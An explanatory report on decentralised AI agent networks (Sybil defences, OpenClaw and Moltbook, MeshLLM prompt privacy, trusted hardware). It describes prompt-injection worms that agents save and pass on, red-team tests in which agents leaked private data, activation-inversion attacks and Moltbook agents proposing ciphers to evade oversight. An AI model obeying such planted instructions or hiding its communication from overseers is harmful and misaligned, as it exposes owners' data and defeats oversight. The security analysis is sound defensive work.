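Wang and colleagues simulated a network in which an agent needs a second agent to generate a marketing poster and a third, with access to the right account, to publish it. False identities in the network advertise inflated scores for how well they match the task.

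The team compared two strategies. One picks the highest-scoring agent without checking it. The other gives test tasks to the top image generators, moves to the next if one fails, and requires signed records from the publisher. The main test used 100 agents, and descriptors lasted 15 seconds.

When 20% of identities were false, the strategy without checks succeeded about 2% of the time, and the strategy with checks about 66%. When 50% were false, the strategy with checks still succeeded about 40% of the time.

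False identities making up 20% of the agents can ruin 98% of the tasks because Alice's agent chooses whichever agent has the highest score. Suppose 100 agents offer to make the poster and 20 are false. A random choice would pick a false one 20% of the time, but when the highest score wins, the attacker needs only one of the 20 to come first. If each has an 18% chance of beating the best honest agent, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. An attacker who advertises a perfect score can succeed even more often.

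This also makes the unchecked strategy a weak comparison, since believing the scores is worse than ignoring them. If 20% of image generators and 20% of publishers were false identities, choosing both at random would avoid them 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, almost the same as the checked strategy's success rate. Random choice would probably succeed somewhat less often than that, because some honest agents would also fail. At 50% false identities, it would avoid them only 25% of the time, and the advantage of checking is much clearer. The team doesn't report a test of random choice.

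The team also simulated different descriptor lifetimes. When agents' abilities changed often, the success rate fell from about 82% with a 5-second lifetime to about 52% with a 60-second one. It stayed near 86% at every lifetime when abilities were stable. The team considers about 15 seconds a good compromise.

Short lifetimes require more messages. As the network grew from 20 to 200 agents, coordination traffic rose from about 3.7 to 19.4 messages per second, while the median time to find an agent rose only from 110 to 124 milliseconds. Renewals probably account for much of the traffic, since 200 agents that each renew every 15 seconds send about 13 messages per second. At the same rate, a million agents would send about 67,000 per second. Frequent renewals also reveal when each owner's device is switched on.

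### What the simulation leaves out

These tests were simulations, and no AI model made a poster. The simulator represents each agent's suitability with a single number, which leaves out the errors a real search can make in interpreting a request. The results are better evidence that checking helps than they are of a real network's success rate.

The simulated agents also found each other through a registry. The design could use a distributed hash table instead, but the search times don't show how fast that would be. In the SemDHT tests, Wang and colleagues ran 200 members over the real internet, and their method completed searches about four times as fast as an older method of searching by meaning. However, those members were programs on rented cloud machines, which are easier to reach than home computers.

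A patient attacker is a more serious problem. Mallory's agent can pass every test, translate 50 contracts well and then steal the valuable one. Hiding tests among real tasks helps against frequent cheating. If 10% of tasks are tests, an agent that cheats every time has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 tasks, but an agent that cheats once has a 90% chance of getting away with it. Even if Alice catches it, Mallory can return with a new identity, so the checks work much better if identities are hard to replace.

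### Making false identities expensive

Charging a fee for each identity is the simplest remedy. At the median costs that Xiong and colleagues measured, manipulating 1,000 reputations would cost about $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base, too little to deter many people. With a fee of $1 per identity, 1,000 false identities would cost $1,000, which is still worthwhile for someone planning to steal $5,000. Higher fees keep out poorer users and hobbyists, and payments can reveal who owns an agent.

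A2A and ANP already impose a small fee indirectly, because a domain name usually costs a few dollars a year. One domain can host many agents, so a reputation system would need to count all the agents on a domain as one reviewer. Relying on domain names would also exclude some honest owners who don't have one. At the IETF meeting, Steven Mih asked the group to consider agents without domain names, so that their owners wouldn't be second-class citizens.

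**Stakes** are deposits that an owner loses if their agent misbehaves. Honest owners get their money back, so a stake can be much larger than a fee. A stake can also deter a patient attacker if it is worth more than anything the agent could steal in one task. But people with little money can't take on valuable work, and somebody has to decide whether an agent misbehaved. If members vote, an attacker can use false identities to cast extra votes. A judge is a new central authority, and may need to see the private messages in dispute.

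**Vouching** requires newcomers to find existing members who will support them. *AgentValve* applies trust networks to payments to limit how much false identities can extract. For example, suppose members will risk up to $20 on each agent they vouch for, and Mallory deceives three members. Even with 1,000 false identities behind those three links, Mallory could take no more than $60. The limit depends on how many honest members Mallory deceives, which is much harder to increase than the number of identities. But newcomers without contacts may struggle to join, and the network needs a record of who trusts whom, much like the one Pilot's registry holds.

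**Verifying people** limits each person to one identity, or a few, by checking official documents or biometric data. This is probably the most effective way to prevent large Sybil attacks, although criminals can buy or rent other people's identities. It is also the most damaging to privacy, because someone has to check the data and may keep it. People without documents can't join. A strict limit also conflicts with the sensible advice of ANP's designers to use separate identifiers for purposes such as shopping and friendships, so that nobody can easily connect them.

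For everyday tasks, vouching with low limits seems the best compromise, because it restricts the damage without requiring anyone's legal name. A network could require large stakes or verified identities only from agents that handle valuable property or sensitive files. Most owners could then remain anonymous, but those with the most private tasks would have to trust whoever checks identities or judges disputes.

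## OpenClaw and Moltbook: agents on personal computers, meeting on one company's site

OpenClaw is the open-source program that ran most of the agents in Calin's Pilot study. Moltbook is a forum where AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw, post and comment. Together they form a mixed design in which each owner hosts an agent at home but the agents interact on one company's servers.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under another name. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, according to a study of how attacks spread between agents, which used the project's own figures (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, *AgentWorm*, 2026).

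### How an OpenClaw agent works

The owner talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one long-running program, the Gateway, that handles all the apps an owner connects, such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Signal. By default it listens at an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. If Alice asks her agent to move a dentist's appointment, roughly this happens:

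1. The Gateway receives her message from WhatsApp.
2. The program builds a prompt from the message and from plain text files on Alice's disk. One file sets out the agent's personality, another its working rules, and others hold its memories and describe its skills.
3. It sends the prompt to a language model, usually on a company's servers.
4. The model replies with an action, such as opening the dentist's website or running a command. The program carries this out on Alice's computer, sends the result to the model, and repeats the process until the task is finished.

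A timer called the heartbeat also wakes the agent at intervals, so it can work when nobody has written to it.

According to *core concepts*, part of ClawDocs' unofficial guide, OpenClaw runs commands with the same permissions as the owner's account. By default, it doesn't ask for approval or use a sandbox. Skills that owners add from the ClawHub marketplace get the agent's full powers. ClawHub automatically scans skills for malware, but Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't require anyone to review the code.

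### What stays on the owner's computer

The agent's memory, settings and passwords for other services all stay on the owner's disk, according to ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview*. An assistant can't do much without sending something out, so the guide's claim that "nothing ever leaves your machine" if the model is local too is too strong. Alice's messages still travel through her messaging app, and anything the agent emails or posts also leaves her computer.

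| Information | Where it is | Who can read it besides Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, settings and passwords | Alice's disk | Any skill or other program running under her account |
| Alice's messages to her agent | Her messaging app | The app's company, unless the app uses end-to-end encryption |
| Prompts, including text from files the agent opens | The model provider's servers | The provider |
| Posts on Moltbook | Moltbook's servers | Everyone |
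| Direct messages on Moltbook | Moltbook's servers | Moltbook, the other agent's owner and both model providers |

Prompts are the largest privacy gap, as with any local agent that uses a model hosted by a provider. Only files the agent never opens stay private. OpenClaw loads the agent's files into the prompt at the start of each session, so a memory stored on Alice's disk goes to the provider every time.

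A local model would keep the prompts private as well, but most home computers can run only small models, and these seem easier to trick. Microsoft tested models in a simulated marketplace and found that small ones such as Qwen3-4b were significantly vulnerable to planted instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. A small local model might therefore keep an owner's data from the provider but reveal it to a stranger's agent.

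### The exposed database

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, as Li reported in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and drafted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

On 31 January the security company Wiz told Schlicht that anyone could read and change the site's entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser included a key to its database, which was hosted by a service called Supabase. Including the key is normal, and is safe if the database has rules limiting what someone with the key can do, but Moltbook had not set any. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

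The database contained:

- about 1.5 million tokens, each of which would let an attacker take over an agent's account;
- about 35,000 email addresses;
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, unencrypted, some of which included working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys.

Wiz also edited a live post to confirm that it could. An attacker could have put harmful instructions into a popular post, where thousands of agents would have read them.

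Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC. Moltbook closed access to the tables of tokens and owners by 23:29 and to the private messages by 00:13. Wiz then found that it could still change posts, and later found more open tables. Moltbook finished the last repair at 01:00. The site went offline for about 44 hours. When it came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

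One missing setting exposed every member's data, and one team fixed the problem for everyone in under three hours. The files on owners' computers were never in the database, which is a real advantage of hosting agents at home. But home hosting did not protect an owner's OpenAI key once an agent had shared it in a direct message.

### How many agents acted by themselves?

About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents in the database, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents a person could register, and a person could post as an agent with a simple script, so a Sybil attack would need little else.

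Li tried to separate agents that ran on their own from those prompted by a person. OpenClaw's heartbeat typically made agents check Moltbook every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.71 ÷ 4 = 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give 5.78 ÷ 4 = 1.44. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

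Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also looked for the origins of six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time would have a long-run coefficient of √(1 − 0.1) = 0.95, so it would land in the middle group even though nobody prompted it. The 44-hour shutdown could distort the results more. Unless the calculation left out the shutdown, an agent with 19 four-hour gaps and one 48-hour gap would score 1.55 and count as human-influenced.

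*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives nearly the opposite estimate, that people steered only 15–20% of active posters. It bases this on posting patterns and profile disclosures, after excluding the 58% of posts that were automated cryptocurrency spam. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers more than two million posts, gives no estimate because Moltbook didn't verify whether agents were autonomous.

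The distinction is also blurry because every owner can write their agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares such an agent to a "programmable persona". An owner could tell an agent to post spam and never touch it again, and the timing of its posts would look fully autonomous. Who wrote the instructions therefore seems more important for accountability than who triggered each post.

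In February Moltbook introduced a maths puzzle in scrambled text, with a short time limit, to keep people out. A person can pass by having a script send the puzzle to an AI model. *When Agents Talk* describes people getting round the site's verification to run large campaigns of spam and hidden instructions.

### Proposals for private channels

Some agents proposed communicating in ways that people couldn't follow. One widely shared post encouraged other agents to create an end-to-end encrypted language. More than 500 posts proposed new languages, either to save money by shortening messages or to evade oversight. One of these languages, Symbiotica, was a cipher made of symbols with strings of bits hidden inside them.

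There seems to be no good public evidence that agents adopted any of these languages for real conversations. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. A language that an agent explains on a public forum also offers little secrecy, since anyone can give the explanation to a language model and ask for a translation.

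Agents certainly used one private channel, Moltbook's own direct messaging, but the operator could read those messages and, until the repair, so could anyone else. OpenClaw agents can get much better secrecy by installing ordinary encryption software, as those on Pilot Protocol did, though this doesn't hide their messages from their model providers. An owner can also check what their agent is discussing by looking at what it has saved on their disk.

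### Sale to Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price, so agents that people host at home to stay independent of large companies now meet on a site that a large company owns. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a spokesperson praising Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Schlicht and the co-founder, Ben Parr, were due to join Meta Superintelligence Labs that month.

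The site is still running, but it grew much more slowly after the first weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted 184,909 agents that had been active, but by the end of the study period only a few tens of new ones were appearing each day. Members were adding about 10,000 posts a day, down from nearly 43,000 at the end of January. In June 2026 Moltbook claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, but had verified a human owner for only 7% of them.

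### Security at home and in the marketplace

Several companies restricted employees' use of OpenClaw in February 2026, with good reason given its default settings. An employee's agent can open customer files, use saved passwords, and read text from strangers in emails, on websites and on Moltbook. A firewall does little to stop a program that is already inside the company's network and acting through a legitimate account. Jason Meller of the password company 1Password and security researchers at Cisco criticised OpenClaw's skills for lacking a robust sandbox. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was at first amazed by Moltbook, warned people not to run the software on their computers.

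In April, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw settings files that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 82 they could analyse, 51 required some form of login to connect to the Gateway, but only three restricted the commands an agent could run and none turned on the sandbox. A login stops an outsider from connecting directly, but it doesn't stop a harmful message that arrives through a chat the owner has already connected.

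People who publish their settings may not be typical owners, and only 14 of the files the team found came from agents in active use. But none of the files enabled sandboxes, so sandboxes are probably uncommon. Convenience is probably part of the reason. One owner reported that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and switched to a weaker setting.

### How an instruction spreads

A language model can mistake a stranger's text for an order, so a message may cause an OpenClaw agent to save an instruction in its settings, which it then loads in every later session. If the instruction includes passing it on, it is a worm written largely in ordinary language, and it spreads to the agent's next contacts without further action by the attacker.

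Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. They counted an attack as a success only if the victim saved the instruction, carried it out after a restart and passed it on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through a skill succeeded most often, at 82%. Repeated attempts raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three. In a further 90 trials, no agent removed the instruction by itself.

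Other agent programs have similar weaknesses. An adapted version of the attack succeeded 57% of the time on Hermes Agent, a separate program with more protections than OpenClaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports chains of three infected agents in each of three agent frameworks, and another chain that crossed between frameworks.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests, with nobody monitoring, on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each representing a person. One message spread to all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data. The message kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the victims' expense, and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

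In another of these tests, the attacker never contacted the victim. An intermediary agent received a request to find out about a colleague, rewrote it as a friendly questionnaire, and obtained the victim's medical schedule, pharmacy and disability accommodation. Nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker. Only someone able to trace messages across the network could have seen the whole path.

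Warnings can spread in the same way. One agent on the Microsoft platform wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

Moltbook contained the kind of material that worms rely on. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory finding that 2.6% of Moltbook's content included planted instructions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that Manik found language urging others to act in 18.4% of posts, though much of this may have been harmless advice. Neither figure shows that a worm spread there.

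### Who can contain it?

Zhang and colleagues also modelled a worm among 40,000 agents. In their model, the share of agents that stay infected in the long run is:

1 − ln(1 ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ ln(1 + k × s)

Here k is the number of agents each agent contacts per round, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, and c is the share of infected agents that owners clean up per round. With k = 5, s = 0.63 and c = 0.05, about 96% of agents stay infected. If owners clean up half of the infected agents per round, 51% stay infected. The worm dies out only if owners clean up at least 76% per round.

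Real outbreaks would probably be slower, because the model assumes that all agents mix evenly and that attacks work as well as they do in the laboratory. The model is still useful for comparing the parties who could respond, because they control different parts of the formula.

**The site's operator** can reduce k by limiting how often agents post, deleting a harmful message or closing the site. With k = 1, cleaning up 39% of infected agents per round would be enough. Moltbook has shown it can act on this scale. Four accounts had produced about 32% of all comments, and their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. But the operator can't reach the harmful instruction, which is in a file on the owner's computer. OpenClaw works with more than 50 messaging platforms, so an agent that Moltbook bans can still infect others elsewhere.

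**The skill marketplace** could close the most successful route by removing a malicious skill, if it recognises one. Hermes Agent checks skills against more than 65 rules, which blocked the original attacks every time but missed all the reworded versions. VirusTotal also gave Pilot's skill a "Pass" despite its warning about a backdoor, which is another reason not to rely on automatic scans. Removing a skill from ClawHub also wouldn't by itself delete the copies owners have installed.

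**The model provider** can reduce s. If many of its customers use OpenClaw, it may notice the same instruction in thousands of prompts and refuse them all. It can also train models to resist, which may explain some of the gap between 40% and 84%. But Microsoft found that even GPT-5 struggled in its network tests, though newer models may do better. A provider also sees only its own customers' prompts, and those customers can switch to another model by changing one line in their settings. If an owner runs a local model, no provider can intervene.

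**Each owner** has the most effective control, and has to use it separately. Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of protection with four of the models, on which 65% of attacks had succeeded:

- Written warnings in the agent's files reduced success to 37% at best.
- Blocking commands stopped the agents from carrying out the attack, but they still saved the instruction and passed it on, so an owner might see nothing wrong while their agent infected others.
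- The sandbox stopped the spread completely, because it discarded the agent's changes to its own settings at the end of each session.

By the team's formula, if owners cleaned up half of the infected agents each round, a worm would die out once about 68% of agents were in sandboxes. But in a survey, nobody used one, and 17,000 people who don't know each other are unlikely to coordinate.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw's developers turn the sandbox on by default, so that an update would protect owners who never read the settings. This would make it harder for an assistant to learn its owner's habits, because it needs to save what it learns. The developers would have to allow that without also letting it save a stranger's orders. Because the software is open source and runs on the owner's machine, anyone who wants their agent to spread a worm could still turn the sandbox off.

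## Buzz and MeshLLM: running a model on other people's computers

OpenClaw agents usually depend on a company's model because most home computers can run only small ones. MeshLLM is open-source software that offers another source of computing power, the idle graphics processors (GPUs) of friends, colleagues or strangers. It links machines into a group, called a mesh, whose members process each other's model requests. The payments company Block has built MeshLLM into Buzz, a workspace for people and AI agents that it released in July 2026.

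Buzz looks like an office chat program, with channels, direct messages and code repositories, and agents take part as members. Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026) promises that when a team runs its own copy, nothing goes through a third party unless the team chooses it. Borrowing a colleague's GPU is one such choice. Block's *Buzz*, an article about sharing computing power, warns that the other machine's owner can see the prompts and that the borrower has to trust the results.

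### What the Buzz server does

Each Buzz community has a server, run either by the community itself or by Block. Block calls it a relay, a term from Nostr, the open protocol for signed messages that Buzz uses. The relay is the "single source of truth", according to Buzz's README. Besides forwarding traffic, it stores messages, reactions and code changes in one log and indexes them for search, so its operator can presumably read what people and agents write in the channels.

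Every person and agent has a key pair. Block's *Buzz!* explains that an agent's owner signs a limited authorisation for it, and the agent then signs its own work. If an agent's key leaks, the community can revoke the agent and end its active sessions without replacing its owner's identity. Agents' memories and cost records reach the server encrypted.

Sharing a GPU is voluntary. Suppose Bob has a powerful workstation, and Alice's agent needs a model that is too large for her laptop. iroh's *Buzz*, an article from the makers of the networking library that connects the two machines, describes the process:

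1. Bob turns sharing on. His Buzz program signs a note containing his machine's current address and posts it to the server.
2. Alice's program fetches the note and checks the address against the membership list and her own connection settings.
3. Her machine connects to Bob's, using his machine's public key to identify it.
4. Her agent sends its request to an address on her own laptop, as if the model were running there, and MeshLLM passes it to Bob's machine.

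The Buzz server's operator learns that Bob is offering a model but not what Alice asks it, because her request doesn't go through the server. If the server fails, Alice can't find new machines, though an open connection to Bob's might survive.

*Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) states that MeshLLM has no central server. No central server runs the models, but connecting to them can involve one. The iroh library uses hole-punching, as libp2p does. If that fails, it sends the encrypted traffic through one of two relays that the MeshLLM project runs in different regions. This fallback makes connections more reliable than in the libp2p design that Trautwein and colleagues tested, which lacked one.

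| Job | Who does it | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members, storing channels, introducing machines | Whoever runs the Buzz server | Channel messages, the list of members and the machines they offer |
| Forwarding traffic when a direct connection fails | The MeshLLM project's relays | Internet addresses, and the timing and size of the traffic |
| Answering a model request | Another member's machine | The prompt and the answer |

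### Sending the whole request to one machine

If a model fits on one machine, MeshLLM runs it there. Alice's laptop encrypts her prompt, and Bob's workstation decrypts it, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer. The workstation has to decrypt the prompt because a language model starts by dividing the text into tokens (words or parts of words). The encryption stops Alice's internet provider, the relays and the Buzz operator from reading the prompt and answer, but both are unencrypted on Bob's machine while it runs the model.

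An agent's prompt often contains much more than the user's request. If Alice asks her agent to reply to her landlord, the prompt may include the tenancy agreement and months of emails. Bob, or any malicious software on his machine, could save all of it.

Other members may receive the prompt too. An owner who sets the model to "auto" in Buzz gets a virtual model called "mesh". In a conference talk, Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?*, one of MeshLLM's developers says this option sends a new request to several models and combines their answers. According to the README for *Mesh LLM*, Block's copy of the project, a model can also get input from two others when its answer is uncertain, and a model that can't process images can pass a picture to one that can. The user sees a single answer and doesn't learn that several machines took part. Alice might therefore think only Bob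 had received her photograph when Carol had it as well.

Bob also gains control over Alice's agent. The agent carries out the actions in the model's reply, so a dishonest Bob could replace the reply with an instruction to upload Alice's saved passwords. He can write this instruction himself, without having to trick a model into giving it as an attacker on Moltbook would. A sandbox on Alice's laptop would limit the damage.

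### Splitting a model across several machines

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and MeshLLM can put different layers on different machines. Suppose a model has 48 layers, and Bob, Carol and Dave each run 16 of them:

1. Bob's machine receives Alice's text, divides it into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers.
2. It runs the first 16 layers, which repeatedly transform the numbers. The results are called activations.
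3. Carol's machine receives the activations, runs the next 16 layers and sends new activations to Dave's.
4. Dave's machine runs the last 16 layers and produces the first token of the answer.
5. That token goes back to Bob's machine, and the process repeats for each further token.

Bob can read the prompt and the answer, Dave can read the answer, and Carol receives only numbers. Splitting the model has given Carol and Dave some access without hiding the text from Bob.

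Dave may also be able to guess the prompt from the answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) treats it as realistic for the last machine's owner to try to infer a prompt from a single answer. Often Dave would need no special method, because an answer such as a letter to a landlord repeats much of the request.

Alice would have more privacy if her laptop ran the first and last layers. Petals, an earlier system for sharing models, keeps at least the first layers on the user's machine. But in the design that Block's README describes, the machine with the most graphics memory coordinates the split, and that is unlikely to be a borrower's laptop.

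### Recovering a prompt from activations

Carol's numbers are more than large enough to encode the original words, even though they look meaningless. In Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, the activations for one token are 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Identifying one token out of a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) tests whether someone in Carol's position could recover the words of a prompt. It compares the prompts "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and "Look at the cat sitting on the floor", and finds that the activations differ far more at the changed word than at the words after it. An attacker can therefore identify each token separately. Carol sends her own text through the mesh, records the activations that reach her machine, and trains a small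 classifier to match activations to tokens. She then runs the classifier on the activations from Alice's prompt.

Other attacks use the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that search for an input that would produce the observed activations. The attack in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) does this one token at a time. By contrast, *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes that the attacker lacks the weights of the layers on the user's machine.

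| Study | What the attacker has | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Unlimited queries and text similar to the victim's | Over 90% of tokens at every layer tested |
| Luo and colleagues | About 32,000 tokens of queries and no sample text | With Phi-3.5, 92% of tokens from an early layer, 40% from a middle one and 14% from the last |
| Dong and colleagues | The model's weights | A 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle of Llama-3, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100 |
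| Słowikowski and Majewski | The model's weights | 97.5% of ten-token prompts, word for word, from GPT-2's last layer |
| Cunningham | The weights of the middle layers only | About 59% of tokens with two layers at home, and 35% with eight |

MeshLLM's users can take little reassurance from Cunningham's lower figures, because the protection requires the user to keep altered versions of the first and last layers private. MeshLLM runs open models that anyone can download in full, so even if Carol stores only 16 layers, she could fetch the other 32.

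Luo and colleagues consider recovering 40% of a prompt's tokens enough to reveal its main ideas. In one example, they recovered 53% of the tokens in a question about the word "Slavs" in Yugoslavia's national anthem, but the subject was obvious.

None of these teams attacked MeshLLM itself, and most of the models they used were small. Słowikowski and Majewski's method took 27.5 seconds per token at its most accurate setting. An earlier method they tested for comparison took 0.65 seconds per token and recovered all 100 of its prompts. At the earlier method's speed, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 11 minutes. Longer prompts and larger models would probably slow the process down, but an attacker can save the activations and work on them later.

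The defences slow the model down or ruin its output. Luo and colleagues cite a method of computing on encrypted data that takes 14 minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding noise cut their attack's accuracy to about 5%, but it also made the model produce gibberish. It is safest to assume that anyone who runs part of an open model can read the prompt, unless protected hardware prevents it.

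### Speed and cost

A split model has to send data between machines for every token, so delay matters more than bandwidth. If each of the three steps between Bob's, Carol's and Dave's machines takes 40 milliseconds, one token takes at least 120 milliseconds before any computation, which limits the model to about eight tokens per second. MeshLLM excludes machines with a round-trip time above 80 milliseconds from splits.

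Cunningham split Mistral 7B between a local GPU and a rented one, with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds between them, and measured 8.7 to 9.3 tokens per second. That is roughly seven words per second, which is fast enough for a person reading the output but slow for an agent that has to process long files and write code.

The figures for MeshLLM come from its developers. In tionis's Hacker News thread *Mesh LLM*, one of them reported about 10 tokens per second with GLM 5.2, a large open model, on two Mac Studios with a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds. Another developer said in the conference talk that speed dropped a lot when the machines were in different Australian states.

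A small model can speed up generation by proposing several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Block's README reports a 38% increase in speed on code, where the large model accepted 75% of the proposed tokens.

Borrowed computing power is cheap mainly because somebody has already bought the hardware. A commenter in the Hacker News thread put the price of a used machine like the larger Mac Studio at around $14,000. The projects don't appear to have published a cost per token that includes electricity, so their costs are hard to compare with a commercial provider's.

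### Checking which model a peer ran

The encrypted connection proves that an answer came from Bob's machine, but it doesn't show which model produced it. Bob could advertise a large model and run a small one. He would gain little from this in Buzz, where sharing is voluntary, but he would save money in a network that paid him for each answer.

Even if Bob is honest, he may not be running quite the model Alice expects. The developer who tested GLM 5.2 had compressed most of it to about two bits per parameter so that it would fit in memory. A model compressed this heavily may give noticeably worse answers than the original, even though it has the same name.

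Alice could send the same prompt to a second machine and compare the answers. But models usually choose tokens partly at random, and different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two machines running the same model can give different answers. She would also be showing her prompt to another person. Test questions hidden among ordinary requests would expose a much weaker model.

Checking a finished answer is easier than writing one, because a model can process all of the answer's tokens together. Alice's laptop could load the promised model from disk a few layers at a time and calculate how likely it was to produce Bob's answer. If the answer was very unlikely, Bob probably ran a different model. The check might take all night and wouldn't reliably distinguish two similar versions of a model, but it wouldn't reveal the prompt to anyone new.

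A split is harder to check because any of the three owners could alter the activations, and Alice would see only a bad answer. A MeshLLM developer, when asked about privacy and this kind of tampering, called them "very tough problems we don't have a good answer for yet" and recommended a private mesh of trusted peers.

### Acquaintances and strangers

Whether that advice is enough depends on who the peers are. Membership in a Buzz community lets someone both read channels and share computing power. If the community is a team of eight colleagues, Alice knows whose machine answered, and Bob has a job and a reputation to lose. If the community admits anyone who asks, membership is very little evidence that Bob is honest.

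MeshLLM also has a public mesh, which its developers offer for experiments, without guarantees. The developer who gave the talk said that thousands of machines sometimes appear in it because someone is attacking it or playing around. One person could therefore run many of the machines available to answer Alice's prompts.

Users can easily join the public mesh without thinking about this, because the command that starts MeshLLM in the README's quick-start instructions also connects their machine to it. A group can instead create a private mesh and share an invitation token, but giving the mesh a name such as "poker-night" also lists it in the public directory.

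Whether an acquaintance or a stranger is the better choice for privacy depends on the prompt. If Alice asks an anonymous question about an embarrassing illness, she might rather have a stranger read it than Bob, whom she will see at work the next day. If the prompt contains her name, passwords or client files, a stranger is much more dangerous. A small model on her own laptop would avoid both problems if it could do the task.

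Sharing also weakens oversight of how people use the models. The Buzz log records what Alice's agent posts and changes in the workspace, but not the prompts it sends to other machines. Bob could notice a harmful request and stop sharing, but he sees only the requests that reach him. MeshLLM also automatically retries a request elsewhere if a machine drops out of a split. Nobody can look across thousands of requests, which is what let Anthropic detect the espionage campaign. The Buzz operator can remove Alice from the community, but she could still send her requests to the public mesh.

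### AXL: sharing results without a coordinator

Agents can also keep their models and data at home and share only their results. Gensyn, a company that builds software for decentralised AI, demonstrated this with AXL, a program that gives each machine a permanent address based on its public key and carries encrypted messages between machines. Ortega, in *Introducing AXL*, describes a group of research agents trying to improve the training of a language model, each on its own GPU:

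1. An agent edits its copy of the training program and runs it for exactly five minutes.
2. It measures how well the resulting model predicts text that it hasn't seen.
3. It broadcasts the result to the other agents, including when the change made things worse.
4. If the result is much better than theirs, the others can copy the program, test it on their own machines and continue from there.

No coordinator assigns the work or keeps the scores. Ortega doesn't give the number of agents or the improvement they achieved, so the demonstration shows how such a group can work, but not that it does better than one with a coordinator.

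False claims of success are easier to catch here than in MeshLLM, because any agent can repeat a five-minute experiment. False claims of failure are a bigger problem. If Mallory's agent reports that a good idea didn't work, the others have little reason to check and may never try it.

Testing a claim also means running a stranger's program, so each agent would need a sandbox, as it would for the code that Worlds send in UNaIVERSE.

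Gensyn has a separate tool that could make a model's answers easier to check. It returns each answer with a receipt that ties it to the model, prompt and settings. If the computation is exactly repeatable, someone else can run it again and see whether the answer matches, but Alice would have to give that person her prompt.

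## Agents sealed inside trusted hardware

When Alice's agent uses Bob's workstation to run a model, Bob can read her prompt because his machine has to decrypt it first. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter.

Some companies seal their own servers inside trusted hardware so that their staff can't read customers' requests. Other developers use it to seal an agent in with its passwords and money, so that nobody, including the developers, can take control of it. They call these agents "sovereign", and sometimes unstoppable.

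### How a machine proves what it is running

Intel and AMD build this protection into server processors, and Nvidia has extended it to graphics processors, which run most large models. Suppose Alice wants to send her medical records to a model on Bob's sealed server:

1. Bob starts the protected environment. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so Bob's operating system sees only encrypted data.
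2. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement. Changing one character of the program would change the measurement completely.
3. The software creates a key pair inside the protected memory and keeps the private key there.
4. Alice's program sends a fresh random number. The processor replies with an attestation, a signed report containing the measurement, the version of the chip's own built-in software, the random number and a hash of the new public key.
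5. Alice's program uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature, and compares the measurement with that of the software she expects.
6. If everything matches, her program encrypts the records so that only the sealed software can decrypt them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The same check can control access to stored data. Alice could leave an encrypted database on Bob's server and release the decryption key only after the report matches.

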